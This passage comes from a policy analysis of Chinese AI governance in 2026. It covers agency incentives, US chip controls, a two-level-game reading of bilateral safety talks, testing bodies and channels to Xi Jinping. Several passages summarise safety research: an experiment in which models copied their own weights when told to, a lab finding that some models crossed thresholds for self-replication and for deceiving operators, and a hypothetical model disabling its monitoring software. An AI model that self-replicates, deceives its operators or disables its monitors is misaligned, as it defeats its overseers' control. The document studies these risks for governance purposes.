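None of these accounts mentions AI. The published summaries are only a few sentences long, so the additional channels that Carras and Wang discussed could include one for AI accidents. But the September agreements suggest that the governments keep AI separate from military crisis communication. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI dialogue and incident channel as item seven. The promised memorandum on military crisis communication comes after the numbered items, and "the Chinese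 and U.S. militaries" agree to conclude it "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) likewise treats the AI channel and the faster work on military communication as separate steps. The wording may indicate that the PLA wants its own officers to handle its crises, which would leave the AI channel to the civilians.

The naval talks may be the easiest place to begin. The rules that the officers reviewed in Shanghai date from 2014 and 2015 and rely heavily on captains and pilots talking by radio. If an uncrewed Chinese vessel cut across the bow of an American destroyer, there would be no captain to call, and the Americans would need to know who was controlling it and whether that person could stop it. Officers could settle these questions as a matter of safety at sea, without agreeing on what superintelligence is or waiting for He Lifeng and Bessent.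 The two navies have agreed on an agenda for their 2027 meetings, but the Chinese navy's statement does not list the items.

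## What would the planning and industrial agencies gain or give up?

The planning agency (NDRC) and the industry ministry (MIIT) promote the companies that build China's frontier models, so almost any civilian safety measure would make their job harder. They have to spread AI through the economy by fixed dates, and their headline targets include numbers for adoption but none for safety. An official who holds back a model for a month can see the drawbacks at once, but the accident that the delay was meant to prevent might never have happened anyway.

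### What the plans require

China's cabinet, the State Council, published the main plan, AI Plus, in August 2025 in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), and told the NDRC to coordinate the work. The MIIT followed in January 2026 with a plan for factories, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). Seven other agencies signed it, including the NDRC and the internet regulator (CAC), but not the science ministry (MOST) or the police.

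| Deadline | Plan | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | AI Plus | New smart devices and AI agents reach more than 70% penetration |
| 2027 | AI + Manufacturing | Three to five general-purpose models in deep use in industry; 1,000 industrial agents; 100 datasets; 500 typical uses |
| 2027 | AI + Manufacturing | Two or three globally influential companies that dominate their "ecosystems" |
| 2030 | AI Plus | Devices and agents exceed 90% |
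| 2035 | AI Plus | China has fully entered an "intelligent" economy and society |

The 70% target is vague because the State Council did not define an agent or specify whether the percentage refers to people, companies or sales. If a phone with a built-in assistant counts, the NDRC could probably report success without any new frontier models. The MIIT's targets are harder to fudge because they are easier to count.

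Both plans also have safety sections. AI Plus calls for risk warnings and emergency response, and mentions opaque models, false answers and algorithmic bias. But these sections set no thresholds. If today's officials behave like the ones Manion studied, who acted on specific instructions and ignored vague ones, they will work on the 1,000 agents first.

The agencies also have to supply the computing power. AI Plus supports Chinese AI chips and very large computing clusters, and the MIIT's plan includes high-end chips for training models. The NDRC and the energy administration also plan to coordinate computing with the power supply by 2027, according to a translation of their plan by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The MIIT also has money to spend. In October it announced that a 60-billion-yuan state AI fund had invested in a batch of projects, according to a Caixin headline.

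In its recommendations for the current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, the Party's Central Committee also asked for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and basic software. At a briefing in Shanghai in July, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's high-technology department, set out five lines of AI work for the period. The first, according to Sina News, was faster independent innovation in models, computing power and data.

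MOST has less to do with adoption. Sheehan notes that its planning work includes finding ways past "chokepoint" technologies, those for which China depends on foreigners. Its interests are therefore longer-term than the MIIT's, though it wants powerful models for research.

### What safety measures would cost

Suppose China required every new frontier model to spend 60 days in government tests before release. Most of the MIIT's 1,000 agents would be unaffected, because software that finds cracks in steel plate doesn't need the newest model. The delay would affect a few developers such as DeepSeek, which are also the most likely to become the globally influential companies the MIIT wants. If their American competitors did not have to wait, foreign software makers might build on the American models instead. So slower releases would do little harm to the NDRC's adoption targets but more to the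 MIIT's hopes of catching up with the United States.

Disclosure could harm the planning and industrial agencies' interests more than delay would. A thorough safety report would normally state how much computing power was used to train a model. American officials could compare that figure with the chips a company is known to own and ask where the rest came from. Chinese companies have trained models in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, according to a Reuters story in The Korea Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026). Even an honest report that a model cannot design a pathogen could therefore, by disclosing the computing power used, give Washington a reason to close the data centre that trained it.

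Limits on open-weight models would conflict most directly with the plans. AI Plus promotes open-source AI so strongly that it encourages universities to give students course credit for contributing. At a press conference on 31 July, NDRC spokesperson Jiang Yi announced that Chinese models had passed 10 billion downloads worldwide, TMTPost reported. Open weights also help with the chip shortage, since foreign users run the models on their own hardware. But if an open-weight model proves dangerous, its developer can't withdraw it as it could a chatbot, because it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

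The agencies could keep most models open and hold back only those that exceed a danger threshold. This would protect most of the 10 billion downloads, but everyone would have to trust whoever ran the test. MOST might also object to some thresholds, because AI Plus promotes large scientific models and the use of AI in biomanufacturing, and a model that is good at designing useful proteins may also be good at designing harmful ones.

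### What they could gain

An accident could delay the planners by far more than 60 days. After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in July 2011, killing 40 people, the government cut train speeds and temporarily stopped approving new railway projects. Railway officials had been building quickly to meet ambitious targets, much as AI officials are now. If an AI agent shut down a provincial power grid, the leadership might order every ministry to stop installing agents until somebody found the cause, and the planners would then miss the 2027 targets.

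Safety tests could also help Chinese companies sell abroad. In October the US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) replied that the country ensures AI is "safe, controllable, and reliable", according to People's Daily's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Published test results would be better evidence for that claim than a ministry statement. They probably wouldn't persuade US officials, but a bank in Brazil or a hospital in Indonesia might want to see them.

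Technical standards offer another advantage. If an international standard requires a test that Chinese companies already run at home, they can comply cheaply while their competitors redesign their products. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports the count from the market regulator, which signed the MIIT's factory plan. The total includes 29 general standards, on subjects such as data and security, and 49 for particular uses such as smart cities. The regulator also announced a guideline, written with several other countries, on generative AI risks such as deepfakes and tampered models.

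These standards show that China's economic agencies already see commercial value in some safety work. They are weaker evidence of interest in frontier AI risk, because a standard for smart water management does not cover an AI agent that escapes from its developer. The MIIT also has its own AI standards committee, separate from the CAC's TC260, so the two agencies could agree that China needs a standard for frontier models and still disagree about which of them should write it.

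### The NDRC's statement of 3 November

The NDRC gave its clearest support for safety rules at a press conference on 3 November 2026. Wang Ruomeng promised to speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law. Wang also promised safety standards and ethical guidelines for the "whole life cycle" of AI, and laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, Caixin reported.

Whole-life-cycle standards could cover models not offered to the public, which the 2023 rules on generative AI left out. They could apply during training, when an AI agent might first try to leave its test environment. Wang did not specify whether they would, or whether companies would have to comply. The MIIT's leaders had already proposed safeguards at every stage of AI development at a meeting in June 2025, according to *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s ‘New National System’* (Johnson,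 2025). The two economic agencies therefore have at least some wording in common on this issue.

Wang's remarks on foreign cooperation were more surprising. According to Sina Finance, Wang told reporters that there had been several AI safety incidents around the world in 2026, and that a Chinese model had helped deal with one of them. Wang was probably referring to the Hugging Face episode. Wang concluded that no company or country could solve the problem alone, and called for closer coordination on reporting vulnerabilities, warning of risks and responding to incidents.

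An incident channel would need all three. Of these, the intelligence service (MSS) has most reason to resist reporting vulnerabilities to foreigners, and nothing in Wang's remarks suggests that it had agreed to do so. Wang also placed this cooperation within a multilateral framework and did not mention the bilateral talks with Washington. Still, an economic planner described AI safety as a practical problem to journalists who had come to hear about growth, which is modest evidence that concern has spread beyond the CAC.

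The promise of a faster law deserves less weight because officials had made it before. The justice minister, He Rong, said in March that the government would speed up research on AI legislation that year, and Jiang Yi promised in July to speed up the law itself. Caixin noted that China still had no national AI law as of early November.

The legislature finished its next session three days after Wang spoke. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists new laws on corruption and Antarctica and a revised water law, but no AI law. Lawmakers did ratify the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China has promoted, which fits Wang's preference for multilateral forums. Three days is too short to show that the promise was empty, because the Standing Committee normally considers a bill three times and meets about every two months. A draft submitted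 in December would probably not become law before spring 2027.

At the same session, lawmakers removed the industry minister, Li Lecheng, who had led the MIIT meeting in June 2025. Xinhua gave no reason and named no successor. His removal came just as the NDRC was promising standards that the MIIT would have to help write.

### How American policy changes the argument in Beijing

Washington loosened its chip controls before the two countries agreed to talk about AI, and tightened them afterwards. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began to judge licence applications to sell certain advanced chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). But in mid-September Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*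 that the licensed chips were still not moving.

By then the two governments were also arguing about distillation, in which a company puts many questions to another company's model, in this case an American one, and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. On 8 September the US government accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this "on an industrial scale", allegedly with Beijing's knowledge, according to China Economic Review's *China warns of retaliation against US AI distillation allegations* (2026). The allegation about Beijing matters for the talks because it implicates the Chinese government.

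MOFCOM rejected the accusation a day later. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique and that American companies also use it on Chinese models. MOFCOM threatened countermeasures if Washington punished the companies, but in the same statement it offered "constructive and professional" discussions on AI. The first round of the dialogue took place eleven days later.

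On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Washington moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres. Companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need an American licence to import advanced chips. The rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies. It is unclear how the exemption applies to Alibaba, which is both an online retailer and a frontier developer.

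The Commerce Department issued the rule, but according to The Korea Times, Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. The rule's title uses the dialogue's vocabulary, referring to "remote access to American super intelligence technology". This gave Chinese officials who already distrusted the talks a strong argument against them. They may have been wrong to see a single American strategy, since Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes an administration divided over chip sales.

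China's two negotiating ministries responded to the rule in nearly the same terms on 17 November. The foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion" and contrary to the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). MOFCOM threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from the leaders' consensus, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry threatened to leave the AI dialogue.

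### The two-level game

The political scientist Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) gives the standard account of how moves like these affect a negotiation. It describes diplomacy as a "two-level game", in which negotiators bargain with foreigners and also need approval at home, whether from legislators, voters or government agencies. The agreements that would be approved at home make up a country's "win-set". A deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

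Suppose Washington wants Chinese laboratories to share the results of their safety tests and would not accept test methods alone. In Beijing, the CAC, the NDRC and the MIIT would all accept sharing methods and results, but nothing about chips, so the two sides' win-sets overlap. Then Washington restricts the overseas data centres. The MIIT decides that results would show the Americans how well Chinese models are doing and which companies to target next, and it will now share only methods. The win-sets no longer overlap, even though neither side has changed its view of how dangerous AI is.

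Foreign pressure can also enlarge a win-set, the range of agreements a government can get approved at home. Putnam's main example was the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to let domestic oil prices rise. Some people in each government already wanted these policies but could not get them adopted until the international deal gave them enough support. Similarly, CAC officials who want stricter tests could tell the MIIT that tests are necessary for stable relations with Washington. This works only if Washington offers something in return. When it imposes restrictions regardless, CAC officials have nothing to offer the MIIT in exchange for accepting the tests.

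The chip rule gives the economic agencies different incentives. Officials responsible for China's chip industry may welcome it, because companies that can't rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia have to buy Chinese ones. Officials who want Chinese models to catch up this year need the foreign chips and have more reason to keep the talks going. The NDRC is responsible for both goals. If Wang repeated the case for international warnings at an internal meeting in late November, colleagues could reasonably have asked why China should warn the people who had just cut off its data centres.

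A small win-set can help in bargaining. He Lifeng could tell Bessent that the MIIT will never approve disclosure without relief on chips, and Bessent could blame Congress for refusing. Either might be exaggerating, and the other would struggle to tell. Putnam's model fits China imperfectly, because Xi can approve an agreement whatever the ministries think. But Putnam also wrote about "involuntary defection", when a government breaks a promise because it cannot get the necessary support at home. That could still happen after Xi's approval if the MIIT took a year to write the instructions.

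### Is Beijing using safety talks to get chips?

Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, thinks China sees America's desire for talks as a chance to win concessions that would help it close the gap in AI. He would combine narrow safety talks with tighter controls, according to Domino Theory, a news site that reported the debate in May.

Some evidence supports this suspicion. China's delegates complained about chips at Geneva, and the CAC's latest safety framework treats export controls as a supply-chain risk. He Lifeng also runs the AI dialogue under a trade mechanism, where exchanging concessions is normal.

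But if the claim were right, Beijing would refuse to talk about safety until it got something, and so far it has not refused. It held the September round twelve days after the distillation accusation, and Xi met Trump three days after the new chip rule. According to the commentator Lü Ningsi, chip controls were not on the September agenda. The January relaxation came before the dialogue existed, so it cannot have been a reward for taking part. The possible delay of the November round could be pressure over chips, but neither government has said so.

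Beijing has also sought American chips less consistently than the claim requires. In July 2025, soon after Washington decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chip again, the CAC summoned the company over alleged security flaws in it. Bloomberg then reported that officials were urging Chinese companies to avoid the chip. A government that wanted chips above everything else would not have discouraged their purchase. Beijing would probably accept looser export controls if Washington offered them, and it complains about the controls at every opportunity, but it probably has other reasons for wanting the talks.

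American experts disagree about how to respond to this interest in chips. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI developers, argues that a smaller American lead would push companies and governments on both sides to neglect safety. Paul Triolo, a consultant at the DGA Group, thinks publicly describing Chinese progress as theft makes technical talks harder. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would consider looser controls in return for a safety pact. The events of November do not settle the argument. The summit went ahead despite the chip rule, as McGuire might have expected, but no separate round of AI talks has visibly followed, which is closer to what Triolo feared.

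### Is Washington using them to slow China?

MOFCOM has accused Washington of seeking "technological hegemony" and a monopoly on computing power. The ministry could easily suspect that American safety proposals serve the same purpose. Bessent has made that suspicion more plausible by saying that the two countries would not be having these discussions if China were as far ahead as the United States is.

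The available record gives little support to the claim that the dialogue is an American trap to slow Chinese AI. Washington already does this openly with export controls and does not need a dialogue to do it. The September agreement does not require China to delay or limit any model. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), on the two presidents' meeting at the White House, reports that Xi has publicly asked for more safeguards while Trump has resisted them, so the safeguards are unlikely to be an American trap.

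Chinese agencies have better grounds to worry that the talks would give Washington intelligence. Former American officials argued in July that the talks would provide valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). They were trying to persuade sceptical Americans, but officials at the MIIT and the MSS can also read the article. The chip rule shows how Washington might use such information. If a Chinese laboratory disclosed that it had tested a model at a data centre in Thailand, Beijing could not be sure that only safety experts would hear about it.

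Exchanging test methods would avoid most of this difficulty. A Chinese laboratory can explain how it tests whether a model helps people make pathogens, without revealing its own model's score or the chips used to train it.

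## Who in China can judge a frontier model, and whose judgment reaches Xi Jinping?

Several Chinese research bodies can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and any exchange of test methods with the United States would depend on them. But they cannot order a company to hold back a model, and their warnings can reach Xi only through other people. The agencies that could act on a bad result mostly lack the skill to run such tests themselves, or to tell an alarming result from a badly designed test.

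### The gap between expertise and authority

The Asia Society's analysts divide the work of governing a frontier model into five jobs: testing the model, judging what the results mean for national security, weighing the cost to industry, dealing with foreign governments, and getting a decision from the political leadership. In China these jobs belong to different organisations, and no body that specialises in frontier risk has authority over the rest.

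If a laboratory in Shanghai found that a new model could plan an attack on a water company's network, its researchers would understand their test but might not know whether the attack would work on a real Chinese utility, because the police hold most of the information about utilities' defences. The analysts say Chinese testing bodies do not seem to have the links with the police, or with cybersecurity and biosecurity specialists, that would let them test models under classified conditions. The foreign ministry, which might have to explain the result to Washington, has no staff who could assess it.

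The United States has a similar problem. Its testing centre, CAISI, has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI, but it is not a regulator and is politically weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because Burns had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government implemented a new executive order.

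| | United States, mid-2026 | China, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests for dangerous abilities | CAISI; the Energy Department for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and other research bodies |
| Access before release | Voluntary; the June order asks for up to 30 days | Compulsory for public services, through the CAC |
| Classified testing | Nuclear tests of Anthropic's models since 2024; the June order adds cyber tests | No known equivalent |
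| Power to stop a release | No general power | The CAC can refuse to register a public service |

The last row shows an important difference between the two countries, whose problems the analysts call parallel. American officials have had to improvise, as when the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model. So a reliable warning about a model's abilities could have more effect in Beijing than in Washington, if the CAC, whose own tests mostly cover content, received and believed it.

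Testers in the two countries also have unequal access to each other's models. CAISI can download a Chinese open-weight model and examine it on its own computers, while a Chinese laboratory can at best send questions to most leading American models. Chinese researchers have argued that serious safety assessment needs access to the system itself. The analysts note that officials in Washington can easily take this argument as a request for American technology.

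### How China got a network instead of an institute

In 2024, Chinese AI specialists campaigned for a national safety institute, which could have put China's testers inside the government. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the campaign to the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced the first such institutes. The campaign also had a practical reason. Sheehan reports that foreign contacts had told China it would need an institute to be considered for the international network's first meeting, in November 2024.

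In June 2024, several Chinese panellists supported the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research centre. A month later the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, without specifying which dangers it meant. Would-be institutes soon appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and some groups put up websites claiming to represent the Chinese institute. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had already announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network". That September he presented a similarly named body to a United Nations audience as roughly China's equivalent of a safety institute.

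The government chose none of the bidders. CnAISDA, the network that emerged, debuted in Paris in February 2025, three months after the date set for the international meeting. Its members include Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Beijing Academy, Shanghai AI Laboratory and two bodies under the industry ministry (MIIT), CAICT and CCID. CCID's inclusion surprised Singer and colleagues because it mostly supports industry associations, including the one for semiconductors. They suggest that it may be there to represent development interests among so many safety experts.

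A network was attractive because no ministry had to give up any work, the leadership did not have to favour one body over the others, and Canada, France and India had recently made the same choice. But nobody gained new powers. Britain's institute started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff, while in mid-2025 CnAISDA seemed to have no budget or staff of its own. Its website was only in English, and its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese, which suggests different priorities for different audiences.

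CnAISDA's reported tie to the planning agency (NDRC) rests on conversations. In 2025, Singer and colleagues thought the NDRC might have sponsored the network, and a year later Sheehan's contacts placed it under the agency. If CnAISDA does sit there, the agency that coordinates AI policy has experts it can call on. But the NDRC also has adoption targets to meet, so a warning sent through CnAISDA would first reach officials whose work it would disrupt. Most members could avoid that route by reporting to their own superiors, as CAICT can to the MIIT.

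### What Chinese laboratories can test

China's testers are better than the weak network suggests. CAICT does much of the technical work behind the MIIT's standards, including testing and certification. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng directs, works for the city of Beijing and appears to test Chinese models. Shanghai AI Laboratory has published the most about frontier risk. Singer and colleagues found that Chinese institutions test models for risks ranging from damaging China's image to advising someone on making dangerous chemicals. They also found that the quality of the tests is sometimes hard to judge.

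In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, which described an experiment that became well known abroad. The red line comes from a statement that Chinese and Western scientists signed in Beijing that March, saying that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The researchers gave a model the tools to operate the computer that stored its weights, told it to replicate itself, and left it alone. A trial succeeded if a separate copy of the model was running at the end.

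Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters succeeded in five of ten trials, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model with 72 billion succeeded in nine, according to a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (Clark, 2025). With so few trials, the results are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 81% for Llama and from about 56% to almost 100% for Qwen, so the experiment does not firmly establish that the Chinese model was better at it. It does show that both models could do it, and a single success is enough to cross a red line that forbids the ability altogether.

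The experiment shows much less about escape. The models had been told to copy themselves, they had access to their own weights, and nobody was trying to stop them. An AI agent leaving a company's data centre would have to get past security, find another powerful computer, and have some reason to try. Officials would need somebody to explain the test. A minister who read only the paper's title would probably think the danger was much closer than the experiment showed, and an official who disliked the conclusion could dismiss it by pointing out that the models were obeying an order.

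Shanghai AI Laboratory has tried to make such results easier for officials to use. In July 2025 it published a risk management framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, and a report applying the framework to Chinese and foreign models. The report uses two thresholds. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, its developer should either withhold it or stop developing it.

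The laboratory found that no model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication and for deceiving their operators, but most models stayed below it. Most models crossed the yellow line for persuasion. The laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical weapons, and wanted more detailed study before drawing a stronger conclusion.

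An update in February 2026 covered five areas and made some tests harder. It added more complex cyberattacks and a self-replication test in which the model had limited resources. It also examined how agents changed as they added to their own memory and tools, which a test of a newly trained model would miss. Models have improved so quickly since mid-2025 that the earlier result on cyberattacks can't be used to judge the models of late 2026.

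The laboratory cannot enforce the thresholds itself. If a DeepSeek model crossed the red line, the laboratory could publish the result, but DeepSeek or a government agency would have to stop the model. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have signed safety commitments that the laboratory could cite, drawn up by an industry alliance that the MIIT guides. But according to the Asia Society's analysts, Chinese testers have not worked inside the country's AI companies as closely as CAISI has in the United States. They may therefore see a model only after its developer has finished it.

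Some experts are gaining rank. Zhou Bowen runs Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs the working group on AI security. Yu Xiaohui, who wrote in the Party journal *Qiushi* as president of CAICT in May 2026, is almost certainly the person who became a vice minister at the MIIT in September. That would put someone who has run a testing body near the top of a ministry, although the ministry's main job is to promote industry. Yu's article opened by describing AI as a strategic opportunity for China.

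### How a warning could reach Xi

If a Chinese laboratory found that a new model switches off the software that monitors it, the laboratory could report the result upward through several channels. Xi might receive a rather different warning depending on which channel it used.

The quickest route to Xi is probably through the CAC. Its technical bodies could pass the result to its director, Zhuang Rongwen, and he could pass it to Cai Qi, who as Xi's chief of staff has more influence than almost anyone over what Xi reads. Asia Society analysts expect the CAC's threat assessments to move quickly for this reason. But Zhuang is also a senior propaganda official, so the CAC might describe the model mainly as one that could escape censorship. That would get Cai's attention, but it might lead to more tests of political answers. If the CAC had already registered the model, its officials would also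 have to admit they had missed something.

The science ministry (MOST) could send the finding to Ding Xuexiang through the Party's science commission. Sheehan has heard people at MOST compare the ministry to the White House science office, and it might be the best agency to explain why a model would interfere with its own monitoring. It is also a major funder of national projects, so it would naturally recommend more research, perhaps in next year's plan. That would be a reasonable response to a trend, but it would be too slow for a model due for release on Friday.

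The armed forces have their own route to Xi. Since 2018, the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission has run "rapid response groups" in cities such as Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen to find commercial breakthroughs and connect them with military users. An officer in one of these groups might see software that can defeat a monitoring system as a useful weapon. As chairman of the Central Military Commission, Xi could read that assessment without any civilian regulator seeing it. The purges have affected this route too. In March 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences removed Liu Guozhi, who had led the science and technology commission until 2021, from its list of members, but the local groups seem to have kept working.

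The intelligence service (MSS) would probably ask first whether a foreign government had tampered with the model. In April 2026 its minister, Chen Yixin, published a survey in *Qiushi* of the threats facing China. Trivium China (2026) lists six, including foreign-backed subversion, espionage and the great-power contest over technology. Chen wrote about AI mainly as an instrument of war, citing its use in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran. But the MSS has access to broader thinking. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank that foreign researchers widely link to the MSS, warned in a May essay on relations with Washington that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises, according to aisafetychina.

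Senior academics would give Xi the bluntest assessment if he asked them. Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Xi has sent him a public letter of praise. Yao told a conference in Shanghai in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the State Council, has joined Yao in international warnings about AI. These academics can write to officials privately as well as speak in public. But officials don't have to listen to them, and universities are expected to align their research with national goals. An adviser who wants to be consulted again also has a reason to propose something the leadership can accept.

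They also have to compete with company founders. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang and Xi soon after the company released its R1 model in January 2025. A founder knows more about a model than any ministry does and can describe it in person, but also has the strongest reason to want it released. Some founders may not be especially worried about the risks. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improving AI "a very plain idea".

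Each of these accounts could be accurate and still leave Xi with a misleading picture. Nobody below him clearly has the job of comparing them. The NDRC, which might seem the obvious choice, is not a technical agency.

### The Politburo's study session

Xi has also heard about AI in Politburo study sessions, in which an expert lectures the Party's senior leaders and Xi then gives a speech. The Politburo has held two on AI, in October 2018 and April 2025. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University gave the 2025 lecture. He specializes in computer vision and has written about keeping people involved in AI systems' decisions.

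Singer and colleagues report that the official account of the 2025 session referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges". It also called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. These practical measures suggest that the leadership had moved beyond general remarks about responsible AI. But a study session is a poor way to deliver a warning, because officials choose the subject and the lecturer in advance, and at the current rate the next session on AI would be in about 2031.

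Xi was still using the phrases from 2025 in July 2026, when he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China should build systems of law, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and keep AI under human control, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. He also referred to "endogenous and derivative risks". Endogenous (or inherent) risks and derivative risks are two of the three categories in the CAC-guided safety framework of September 2025. Xi's speechwriters may have found the words elsewhere, but the match is some of the best public evidence that technical experts' vocabulary can reach Xi.

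Singer and colleagues suggest that the people behind CnAISDA may have influenced the 2025 session. The timing fits, since the network had debuted two months earlier. But the Central Committee had already called for supervision of AI safety in July 2024, while the experts were still arguing about who would run an institute. The leaders may have accepted CnAISDA because they were already interested in safety or, as Singer and colleagues think more likely, because they wanted a seat at foreign meetings.

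### The *Qiushi* essay on models escaping control

The strongest warning about frontier AI in a leading Party publication appeared in *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's journal of theory and policy, on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (roughly "How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, which could threaten human survival.

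The journal gave no affiliation for Qing Yuan. Party publications often use pen names for articles by a group of writers, and Qing Yuan may be one. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the warning came from a ministry, a group of academics or the journal's own staff.

Qing Yuan writes that models have begun to escape, but cites no case. The rest of the sentence describes what might happen during a *zhineng baofa*. Jacquesthibs translates this as "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI could improve itself faster and faster, and notes that some Chinese readers take it as a looser "burst" of intelligence. "Explosion" seems more likely, because an earlier paragraph describes advanced agents that keep evolving on their own and whose limits ordinary tests cannot predict.

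According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. In February, *China Daily*'s *Superintelligence development* (2026) had gone further in one respect, arguing that it was better to "slow down a bit" than to risk an irreversible disaster. But *China Daily* is an English-language newspaper aimed largely at foreigners, while Party officials study *Qiushi* to learn what they are supposed to think.

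Publication in *Qiushi* means that editors close to the leadership considered the warning acceptable, not that any ministry has been told to act on it. The essay quotes Xi several times, and one passage on risk repeats his July speech almost word for word, but it does not attribute the sentence about human survival to him. This matters because an official can safely act on Xi's words and takes more of a risk by acting on Qing Yuan's. The editors do not seem to have regretted the sentence, since *Qiushi*'s website repeated it in a digest on 27 November.

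The warning is surprising because Beijing had been dismissing similar ones from abroad. The Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reports that China objected to "fearmongering" in September, after American AI executives spent a week talking about the danger to humanity. It argues that Beijing was more afraid of people using AI to tear society apart. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, explains that Chinese officials saw calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. The two positions are compatible, because *Qiushi* accepts that AI could escape human control but never proposes developing it more slowly.

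The essay also uses the danger to make a political case. It argues that no single country can manage such risks, criticises unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive "clubs", and recommends the United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded. The warning probably supports Chinese diplomacy, but the author could have made the same case with deepfakes and attacks on power grids, which the essay also discusses. A writer who thought talk of extinction was foreign propaganda would not have needed to include it.

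The essay's proposals are much milder than its warning. It recommends using AI for monitoring, safety testing and emergency response, and it calls for red lines, but it does not define them or say which agency should do the testing. It recommends that international cooperation start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. An official at the CAC or the MIIT could therefore follow the essay without changing how frontier models are tested.

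## What do earlier US-China negotiations show?

China has changed its conduct after negotiating with the United States, most reliably when its top leader had ordered a specific act and foreigners could see whether it happened. Whether the agency concerned took part in the talks mattered less than one might expect. The evidence comes from a 2015 deal on commercial hacking, the 1996 nuclear test ban, the climate talks, police cooperation against fentanyl, and a 2023 round of nuclear arms control talks that produced nothing. Disputes over Taiwan also stopped three of the five, at least for a time, whatever China's agencies thought of the arrangements.

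### Commercial hacking, 2015

In May 2014, the US Justice Department indicted five PLA officers for stealing trade secrets from companies such as Westinghouse and U.S. Steel. By summer 2015, newspapers were reporting that President Obama was ready to impose sanctions on Chinese state companies and officials. Segal and Laskai explain in *A New Old Threat* that sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first summit in Washington that September, so Beijing sent one of the Party's most senior officials to negotiate.

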